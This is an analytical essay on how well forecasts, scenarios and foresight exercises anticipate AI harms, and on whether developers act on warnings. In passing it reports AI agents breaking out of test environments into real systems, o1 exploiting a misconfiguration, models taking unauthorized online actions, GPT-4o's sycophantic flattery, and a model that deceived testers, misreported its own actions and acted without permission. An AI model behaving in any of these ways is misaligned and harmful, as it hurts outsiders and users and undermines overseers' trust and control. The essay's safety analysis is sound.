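In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned that testing an AI system with human-level intelligence might not be safe, because it could tamper with the test environment or copy itself onto the internet. They were mostly imagining a system clever enough to escape. That fits OpenAI's Hugging Face incident well, since OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment. It fits Anthropic's incidents less well, because the internet connection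 was open from the start.

A closer warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. During a similar hacking exercise, the computer that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a configuration mistake in the system running the test and used it to get the secret information anyway. It didn't reach anyone outside OpenAI, which described the episode in the safety document it published with the model. Like some of Anthropic's incidents, the episode involved a target that the model couldn't reach and a configuration error that the testers hadn't noticed. It happened at least 16 months before the first of Anthropic's incidents.

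People had already described this failure in theory, and one developer had published an account of a near miss, but Anthropic still had not made checking for it routine. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring them live, could have exposed the problem. It also explains that nobody had thought this urgent because an exercise with only fictional targets may seem low-risk.

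A premortem on the exercise itself might have helped. If someone had asked the team to imagine that its test had damaged a real company and explain how, one of the first answers would surely have been that the internet was on. That is easy to say afterward, and checking the connection would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

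### How fast AI would improve

A correct warning can still leave a developer unprepared if its timing is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and Todd counts his own forecasts among the failures.

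| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054, the median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
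| AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, and only slightly. Todd calculates that someone who read their six-month predictions as meaning six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This record weakens the case for discounting the leaders' predictions on the grounds that they have products to sell. They also see unreleased models.

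Todd attributes many of his early errors to AI progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts became more accurate.

The record for 2025 alone looks better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the year's results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on which forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. That error matters for anticipating harm because, several months later, models were breaking into real companies during exercises of the same general kind.

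Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Wise found the opposite pattern in older American predictions, which were better about technology than about its effects. But a prediction of little change is easy to get right for a couple of years, and it shows little about whether the same people would foresee a large effect.

### Two scenarios and their grades

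In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly expected chatbots to become popular and then develop into agents that could use computers and work for long periods. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them in 2024 rather than 2022. His estimate that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots by 2026 was too low.

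Kokotajlo's main prediction of social harm did badly. In the story, governments and political movements use AI for propaganda and censorship on such a scale that liberals and conservatives end up with separate versions of the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, but added that AI propaganda might be having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. That is possible, but he can't claim credit for predicting a harm that nobody can detect.

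Another reader checked 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven completely wrong. About one in ten predictions for 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with nearly one in three for 2024. Errors tend to accumulate this way in any story where each year builds on the last.

Writing the story did lead Kokotajlo to a question he hadn't considered. Once he had imagined millions of people talking to chatbots, he realized that they would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings, and that companies would have to decide how to train the answers. Companies now disagree about how to do this. The evidence is only one person's recollection, but this is the kind of benefit that advocates of scenarios expect.

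Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. By October 2026, Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, which made *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, although many readers had dismissed it as science fiction.

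The writers also made a few predictions about harm in 2025. They correctly expected that training AI to write code and browse the web would make it good at hacking. They predicted that products would no longer produce unprompted outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. That prediction was less clearly right, because in July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler on X. Users had encouraged some of the behavior, so the group wasn't sure whether to count it against the prediction.

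The authors graded most of these two scenarios themselves, although they published their reasoning and admitted clear mistakes. Both scenarios are also mainly about what AI will be able to do. The most alarming harms in *AI 2027* come later in the story, so its good record on revenue and coding doesn't show whether they will happen.

### A forecast that nobody can score yet

The largest recent attempt to estimate AI's harms is the Delphi survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause harm of various sizes by late 2030. They considered five risks the most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or countries, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

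The experts estimated that if organizations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance.

Nobody can score these estimates before the period ends, but with 24 risks at 5% each, the expected number that cause a catastrophe is 1.2. Without extra safeguards, it is at least 2.1 (18 risks at 10% and six at 5%). The categories overlap, so the same disaster could be counted more than once. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

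If no new safeguards were introduced, and the risks were independent and had exactly those minimum probabilities, the chance of reaching 2031 without a catastrophe would be about 11%. Because the risks overlap, the true chance would be higher, so five years without a catastrophe would count against the experts' estimates without refuting them. Some results will also be hard to judge, since the definition of a catastrophe includes damage to things like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, so other people can score the forecasts.

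The organizers supplied the list of 24 harms, so the survey tests how well experts can estimate harms, not whether they can name new ones. A catastrophe that fit none of the descriptions would show that the list was incomplete, even if all the estimates were good.

The table below gives the earliest clear warning discussed here for each harm, though there may be earlier ones.

| Harm | First clear warning | Outcome so far | Verdict |
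|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence campaigns that use AI | 2018, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Many campaigns with little reach; a more successful one in 2026 relied heavily on people | Methods foreseen; little evidence of the feared effect on public debate |
| Medical spam and racist roleplay | None that shaped OpenAI's first defenses | Common enough by 2022 that OpenAI changed how it detected misuse | Missed or underestimated |
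| Separate internets for liberals and conservatives | 2021, by Kokotajlo | Has not happened | Wrong so far |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | 1976 for simple programs; 2021 for language models | Lawsuits over suicides and delusions | Named early, but without an estimate of its size; courts are still weighing the cause |
| Nonconsensual sexual images | Late 2017, when people were already making them | Widespread, and much easier to produce | Reported rather than foreseen |
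| AI agents harming outsiders during tests | 2016 in theory; a near miss in 2024 | Break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 | Named, but developers didn't prepare well enough |
| Catastrophe from any of 24 AI risks | Late 2025, in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | The forecast period ends in late 2030 | Not yet scorable |

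## Whether foresight finds AI harms that testing and threat models miss

A developer that already runs red teams and writes threat models needs to know what a foresight exercise would add. The measure is added yield, meaning the real harms that the exercise finds and the existing methods miss. A workshop could identify every harm that later occurs and still have an added yield of zero if the red team had also identified them all.

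Suppose the makers of the companion chatbot hold a workshop and list 30 possible harms. A red team, working separately, lists 20. Six harms are on both lists, so the two groups have found 44 different harms, 24 of them only in the workshop.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, returning it to the lake and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The workshop named 6 of the red team's 20 harms, or 30%. If its 30 harms are also 30% of all harms, the total is about 100 (30 / 0.3). The two lists contain 44 different harms between them, so about 56 are on neither.

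That estimate is too high if the two methods look in different places, as a workshop and a red team probably do. Suppose the chatbot really has 70 possible harms, and each group is much better at finding some than others:

| Source of harm | Possible harms | Workshop names | Red team names | Both name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people use the chatbot | 40 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Faults in its answers | 30 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
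| Total | 70 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

The overlap is still six, so the formula still gives 100, which is 30 too many. The lists share few entries because the groups searched different areas, but in the formula a small overlap always raises the estimate of how much remains to be found. The estimate can also be too low. If both groups have read the same news stories, they will name the same well-known harms, and their lists will look more complete than they are.

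The estimate also depends on which entries a judge counts as the same harm. If the judge matches "users become dependent" with "users skip counseling", the overlap rises from six to seven and the estimate falls from 100 to 86. A company should treat the formula as a reminder that both lists are incomplete, and not rely on the number.

### From named harms to real ones

So far the two groups have only named harms, and some of those will never occur. Suppose two years after release, outside judges find that 17 harms have occurred. Four were on both lists, five were only on the red team's, and three were only on the workshop's. The other five were on neither list.

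The workshop raised the number of real harms the company identified from 9 of 17 (53%) to 12 of 17 (71%), but the staff had to consider 24 extra possibilities to find the additional three.

Whether that justifies a workshop depends on how bad the three harms were and what else the company could have done with the time. A second red team would also have found something new. If it would have found four more real harms of similar severity in the same hours, the company should have chosen the second red team, even though the workshop found new harms too.

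Researchers who study methods for finding AI harms usually count the harms that people or tools identify, then ask experts how plausible those harms seem. Most don't check whether foresight finds harms that testing and threat models miss.

### A futures wheel with people and AI agents

In one of the most thorough of these studies, Fröhling and colleagues compared how AI agents and people did on the companion chatbot, the AI toy, the griefbot and the death app.

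For each use, six agents worked through three rounds of consequences without seeing each other's answers. All six ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, but each had a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The agents sorted the consequences they had listed into risks and benefits, and another model removed the duplicates. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each use. Depending on the use, runs averaged 86 to 110 consequences and 27 to 47 distinct risks.

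The human participants were 42 experts and 42 laypeople recruited online. Each worked alone, and 18 in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. Without that help, experts came up with 7 to 17 risks per use and laypeople with 14 to 20.

Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. Of these raters, 170 rated 110 of the agents' risks and 120 rated 89 of the human participants' risks. They judged 103 of those 110 agent risks to be systemic, meaning their effects would reach well beyond individual users to areas such as public health or society at large. For people working without AI help, the share of systemic risks was usually much lower. Only 12% of the expert participants' risks for the griefbot were systemic, although all of their risks for the death app were.

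The raters considered the risks the human participants identified less novel than the agents' but more likely and more severe. Different experts rated the two sets, so small differences in the scores mean little.

These scores are experts' opinions, and nobody checked the risks against actual events. A high likelihood rating shows that experts found a risk plausible. The raters may also have favored familiar risks, which would help explain why they rated the least novel ones most likely. Since no red team took part, the study can't show whether one would have found the same risks.

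Many of the risks the agents listed would be hard to check even in 20 years. One entry for the companion chatbot is deepening inequality that leads to "widespread social unrest and instability". If that happened, nobody could say how much a chatbot had contributed. The 21 systemic risks listed for the chatbot don't include encouraging suicide or making sexual advances to teenagers, although people had already reported chatbots doing both. The researchers were looking for effects on society as a whole, so these omissions aren't a failure by their own standard, but a company that relied on the list would miss some of the worst harms to individual users.

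The study also shows that a method may still be missing many risks when it stops producing new ones. After about 20 runs, further runs added few new risks. Yet when seven specialists reviewed 85 of the risks the agents had identified for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, they thought of 19 more. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Another thought the death app could create a gray market in drugs.

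The agents helped the specialists too. Some said the list contained risks they had never thought of in that way, and that starting from it was easier than starting from a blank page. They also rejected some entries. One pointed out that data breaches could happen with any AI product, and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

Two of the same researchers later tested whether a better starting list helps people find more risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) again used a companion chatbot. The program begins with roles such as developer, user and regulator. A language model agent plays each role and suggests other people who influence the chatbot or are affected by it, until few new roles appear. The program links each role to the ones it suggested, has the agents brainstorm along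 those links, and prioritizes risks from agents that connect otherwise separate groups. The idea is that someone who deals with both therapists and insurers, for example, may notice a harm that neither would see alone.

The resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and 0.5 points higher than those from a simpler group of agents. They were no less plausible or severe.

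The researchers then gave the chatbot to 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, split into 11 teams, for a futures-wheel exercise. Some teams started from a list of risks that 45 AI practitioners had brainstormed, and the others from the agents' list. Teams with the agents' list named more risks, especially risks to society and from how people interact with chatbots.

This comes closer to measuring what foresight adds, because the practitioners' list reasonably approximates what a developer's own staff would think of. But 11 teams is a small sample, and a longer list may contain no more real harms than a shorter one. The practitioners were also brainstorming, whereas a red team would have had a working model to attack. Zhou and colleagues argue that automated red teaming depends on threat models chosen in advance and struggles with harms that emerge from interactions among many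 people. That may be true, but their experiments didn't test it, because they compared only different ways of brainstorming.

### Stories written by the public

Another way to find harms is to ask non-experts to write stories about the future. According to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, non-experts helped write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the works reviewed.

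In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked people in the United States to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect them or society. They kept 106 stories after removing those that were off topic or probably written by an AI. Participants took about 45 minutes on average and earned $9.75 each, so the 106 stories cost only about $1,000 in fees.

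About 38% of the stories described harm to individuals and 25% described harm to society, while 44% described benefits to individuals. Writers worried about relying too much on chatbots, becoming isolated, and losing their privacy, their jobs, or the ability to think for themselves. Rarer ideas included a falling birth rate as chatbot users withdrew from other people.

The study had no comparison group, and nobody has scored the stories against later events. The most common worries in the stories were also already familiar. A developer who had read the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy would have learned little new about the general risk of relying on chatbots. The stories' main advantage is that they show the risk in someone's daily life, which may help a developer see how it could happen.

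An earlier study, *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), offers a better comparison. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger collected stories about AI and the news from people in the European Union. They analyzed 119 stories, 35 from news consumers, 41 from professional content creators and 43 from technology workers. The stories contained 50 specific harms. Some, such as addiction and lost revenue, came up in stories by consumers and content creators but not in those by technology workers.

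Part of that difference comes from the instructions, which told each group to make the main character someone from that group. Even so, the study shows that a company that asks only its engineers could hear about hacking and loss of control but miss harms such as a freelance writer losing their income.

The researchers also compared the harms in the stories with those in earlier expert lists, which were drawn mostly from published research. The stories added the financial troubles and moral dilemmas of media workers, but none mentioned AI's environmental harm, which several of the expert lists include. Each method included harms that the other had left out, which is a reason to use both.

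The researchers call validation a crucial next step. They set the stories five years ahead, in 2028, so someone will soon be able to check which of the 50 harms occurred.

### Tools that suggest harms to developers

Some researchers have built software that suggests possible harms while a developer is still designing a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier tools, AHA! and Farsight. With AHA!, a developer describes how people will use an AI system, and a language model writes examples of how the system's failures could hurt particular groups. Farsight is for people writing prompts for a new AI product. It finds reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt, and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit.

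RiskLens, their own tool, ranks 2,034 past incidents by how relevant they are to a new product. It compares the wording of the descriptions and eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the wording suggested a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train its image generator.

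The researchers tested RiskLens against that simpler program on 50 products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which of two suggested incidents was more relevant, and it preferred the one from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). RiskLens did about as well on newer products, winning 128 of 150 comparisons (85%).

This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4o also supplied the relevance scores that the researchers used to train RiskLens, so the comparison partly measures how well RiskLens learned GPT-4o's preferences. But one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring.

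In a separate study, 21 people with experience of AI each drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, including completeness and rigor. The study had no control group, so an hour of further thought without the software might have raised the ratings just as much.

A tool like this can suggest only harms that resemble past events. That could still be very useful, since the best early warnings about older technologies also concerned familiar hazards. But it would be closer to a record of other companies' mistakes than to foresight, and a good threat modeler could use the same record.

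Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, instead start from a possible cause of harm, such as training data that underrepresents some groups of patients. They put the problem into a short story, then ask people and a language model which harms might follow and for whom. The researchers tried this for medical diagnosis and hiring. A developer could use the method before collecting any data, but the answers show only which harms people consider plausible.

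### What developers and researchers listed, and what happened

Lists of harms can be compared with recorded incidents. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, in which developers describe their models and, ideally, the models' risks. They found about 3,000 distinct risks. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which they treated as representing researchers' views in general, and with 869 incidents in a public database.

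| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud and manipulation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). Those categories also made up about half of the incidents, so the developers' concerns were reasonable. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, and Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers paid them too little attention. One card warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Scammers have since used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

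The percentages measure how much attention each category received, not recall. A list with one entry about fraud and 99 about bias has still named fraud, while researchers could devote 22% of their list to malicious use and still miss the most damaging scam. The lists also may not have been written before the incidents, so the comparison doesn't test foresight.

The model cards are strong evidence that developers give risk little attention, but weak evidence that they can't foresee it. About 85% of the cards with a risk section said nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the standard template blank. Most of the remaining risk sections were copies. A developer who leaves the section blank may still know that criminals could misuse the model.

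The case against the researchers is weaker still, since the gap for malicious use is only five percentage points. Different labeling could explain much of that gap, because people sorted the researchers' risks into categories while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When GPT-4o sorted the researchers' risks as a check, it put 32 under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. That would raise the researchers' share by about three points, unless GPT-4o also moved many risks out of that category.

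These results are also hard to apply to frontier developers. Hugging Face hosts models from both companies and hobbyists, and a public model card doesn't necessarily list every threat the developer has considered. OpenAI, for example, had been looking for scammers among its users for years, regardless of what its model cards said.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined how harm occurred in 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases. Two of the researchers read and classified every incident, which could have more than one cause.

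Problems with how people used the systems came up 301 times. Malicious use made up 198 of these, and much of it involved faked images, voices or videos of real people. Problems in development and testing, such as a chatbot inventing facts, came up 118 times. Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as women whose faces appeared in pornography or employees who sent money to a fake version of their boss.

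Li and colleagues argue that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use it. A red team that only reads a chatbot's answers may never consider the person whose voice a criminal has copied. But a threat model that starts with the criminal would include that person, so the need to protect non-users is at least as strong a reason for wider threat modeling as for foresight.

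Studies of other collections of incidents had different results. Malicious use appears in about 40% of these 499 incidents, but deliberate abuse caused only 15% of those in RealHarm, which only includes published conversations that embarrassed a company. Velázquez and colleagues analyzed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system and weren't malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference. A developer that wants to learn from incidents should therefore choose cases that resemble its own product.

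### Were the harms already on someone's list?

Li and colleagues identified 41 types of harm in the incidents. Only one was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", and their example was magazines that had to stop accepting submissions because AI-written stories overwhelmed their editors.

This is weak evidence that foresight has almost nothing left to find. The researchers built their categories from earlier taxonomies and then fitted the incidents into them, so most incidents were likely to match something. One of those taxonomies had also been tested on reported incidents. The categories are broad too, so a developer could know all about "impersonation" and still not expect a criminal to pose as the chief financial officer on a video call.

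The magazine case shows that a broad list can miss a specific harm. Earlier work had discussed AI's possible long-term effects on human creativity, but none of the literature that Li and colleagues reviewed described an editor starting the week with 500 bad stories to read. A futures wheel that began with "anyone can write a story in a minute" might have identified this problem in two steps, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

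The study also found only six cases in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use of its system. This is weak evidence that a lack of foresight was rarely the problem, because the researchers worked from public reports, which seldom show what a developer had expected. They also defined each cause narrowly, so a case in which a developer foresaw a fraud but underestimated it would not count.

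A more serious gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that incident databases record single events, so they are unlikely to include harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of critical thinking. Journalists are also more likely to report harms that make good stories, such as a faked video of a politician, than harms such as badly cleaned training data. Anyone who used these databases to score a foresight exercise would give it no credit for some of the harms that foresight is supposed to be good at finding.

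### What a direct comparison would take

None of these researchers had a foresight group and a red team examine the same frontier model, so their results can't show how many additional harms foresight finds. The results do support the claim that different people name different harms. The specialists added risks to those the agents had named, and the storytellers raised harms that the expert lists lacked. It is much less certain that these additional harms will occur.

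A foresight exercise will probably add few new categories of harm for a developer that already knows the main taxonomies and incident databases. It is more likely to add details about who gets hurt and how. "Overreliance" is on many lists, but someone could read the word without thinking of the veterans who might lose their counselors. That detail helps the developer decide whom to talk to and what to measure.

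A fair test of foresight compares a workshop's findings with everything the company tracks, including customer complaints, not just its threat models. Safety frameworks cover so few risks that their threat models will omit almost anything a workshop names. But the workshop has found nothing new if the company's usage policy already bans the behavior and its staff already look for it.

Researchers could get a rough answer fairly quickly by choosing a product that launched two years ago and an AI model whose training data ends before the launch. Agents running on that model would complete a futures wheel about the product, and judges would compare their list with the developer's red-team report from the time and with what has happened since. The agents couldn't know the outcome, which is hard to guarantee with human participants. But the result would apply only to foresight by AI agents, and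 an older model might do worse than a current one.

A test with sealed lists, like the one suggested earlier for the chatbot company, would involve people and take longer. To make it fair, a developer could add a second red team that works separately from the main one and gets the same number of hours as the foresight group. Comparing the additional harms each group identifies would show whether foresight does better than more testing. The judges would also have to survey users and their families every few months, because a database that records a fraud within weeks may never record the loss of a friendship.

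## Whether developers act on what foresight tells them

A foresight exercise that finds a new harm protects people only if someone changes a product because of it. Developers rarely publish how they weighed a warning before a launch. OpenAI did so after an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025. Its employees had discussed the risk, but the company had no test for it and released the update anyway.

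### The April 2025 update

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

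The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

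The update then went through the usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of the tests that counted toward the launch decision measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. Employees who specialized in model behavior talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it.

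Although the testers were uneasy about the update, OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Naming, testing or deciding?

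OpenAI had named the risk, at least in general terms, but nobody seems to have connected it with the new thumbs-up score. A futures wheel that began with "we reward the model when users click thumbs-up" would probably have reached "it learns to agree with them" in the first ring and "it agrees with someone who wants to stop taking their medication" in the second. A short exercise might therefore have helped by linking a known risk to a particular change, rather than by finding a new risk.

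The clearer failure was that OpenAI's launch approval process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on closely related problems, but their work hadn't become part of that process. A sycophancy test would have given managers a number to weigh against the good results from the user trial. OpenAI began adding such tests after it withdrew the update.

The decision was also a mistake, as OpenAI acknowledges, though it is easier to understand. Testers must often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But the managers gave too much weight to the user trial. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model is likely to do well in a trial that measures what users like.

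Invented figures can show how little the trial could reveal. Suppose one update in ten is dangerously flattering. Users like 90% of the flattering updates and 70% of the sound ones. Expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 20% of the sound ones. A good result in the user trial then raises the chance that an update is flattering from 10% to 12.5%. If the testers' unease is independent evidence, it raises the chance further, to 30%. A manager who saw this would probably want at least another week of testing.

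I would therefore put most of the blame on testing, and the rest on a decision that treated popularity as evidence of safety.

OpenAI wrote this account itself and didn't say how specific the early discussions were or who made the decision. It did admit that it missed a change in how people used ChatGPT. By 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of the company's safety work. Horizon scanning is meant to catch changes like this, and the evidence for this one was in OpenAI's own product.

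The episode also supports the skeptics who would rather make mistakes easy to correct than try to predict them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, whereas Britain took a century to go from the first warning about asbestos to a full ban. OpenAI could act quickly because users saw the flattery in their own conversations and the company still had the old model. If a harm took three years to appear, users would not see it in their conversations and the company would no longer have the old model.

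### A test result that stopped a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It canceled the release planned for October because, in the company's words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that people had expected the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

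The model had fallen short in tests of whether it followed people's intentions. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

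In spring 2025 the same kind of result might not have stopped a launch. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to start treating deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and user trials looked good. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave the company a strong reason to be careful regardless of the promise.

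Both models had a fault that someone noticed before launch. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the evidence was a test result that the company had agreed to take seriously, while for the 2025 update it was a feeling that some testers had.

### Has a foresight exercise ever stopped a launch?

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer canceling a launch because of a scenario exercise, a Delphi survey or a futures wheel. In the nearest cases, such as OpenAI's nine-month delay of the full GPT-2 in 2019, the developer acted on anticipated harm, but no such exercise is known to have informed the decision.

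OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations is another case. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company halted the project indefinitely in March 2026. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, since there was little hard data. If that was the main reason, the company held back a product because of a slow social harm that no red team could have measured. But Newser also describes the project as one of several "side quests" OpenAI had dropped, so the company may have wanted its staff to work on something else.

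OpenAI's handling of the original Astra model is a better example of thinking ahead that changed what a company did. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability before any of its models had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The preparation came from a threat model, though, so this success is at least as much evidence for threat modeling as for structured foresight.

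The lack of canceled launches is weaker evidence against foresight than it may seem, because a good foresight exercise would stop or change an idea while it was still a paragraph in a planning document, and outsiders would never hear about it. Developers run tests on finished models, which often have a name and a release date, so a cancellation at that stage makes the news. Developers could settle the matter by publishing a few examples of designs they changed after a foresight exercise. If they have such examples, they have a good reason to publish them, because it would make them look careful.

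### What developers commit to

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

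The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if, on every criterion, it copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

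Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. Their frameworks concentrated on risk categories chosen in advance and didn't describe how the companies would notice other risks.

Governance, which determines whether anyone acts on a warning, has the largest gap between the median score and what companies could achieve by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Only Anthropic documented anything like a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as important as pausing development.

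Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A developer could run foresight workshops that its framework doesn't mention, or fail to hold the ones it promises. The scores also depend on judgment and on an ideal that SaferAI helped develop. One of the report's authors led the earlier work behind the criteria. The scores describe frameworks as of late 2025, and several developers have revised theirs since. Even so, a company with a good process for finding new risks would have had little reason to leave it out of its framework.

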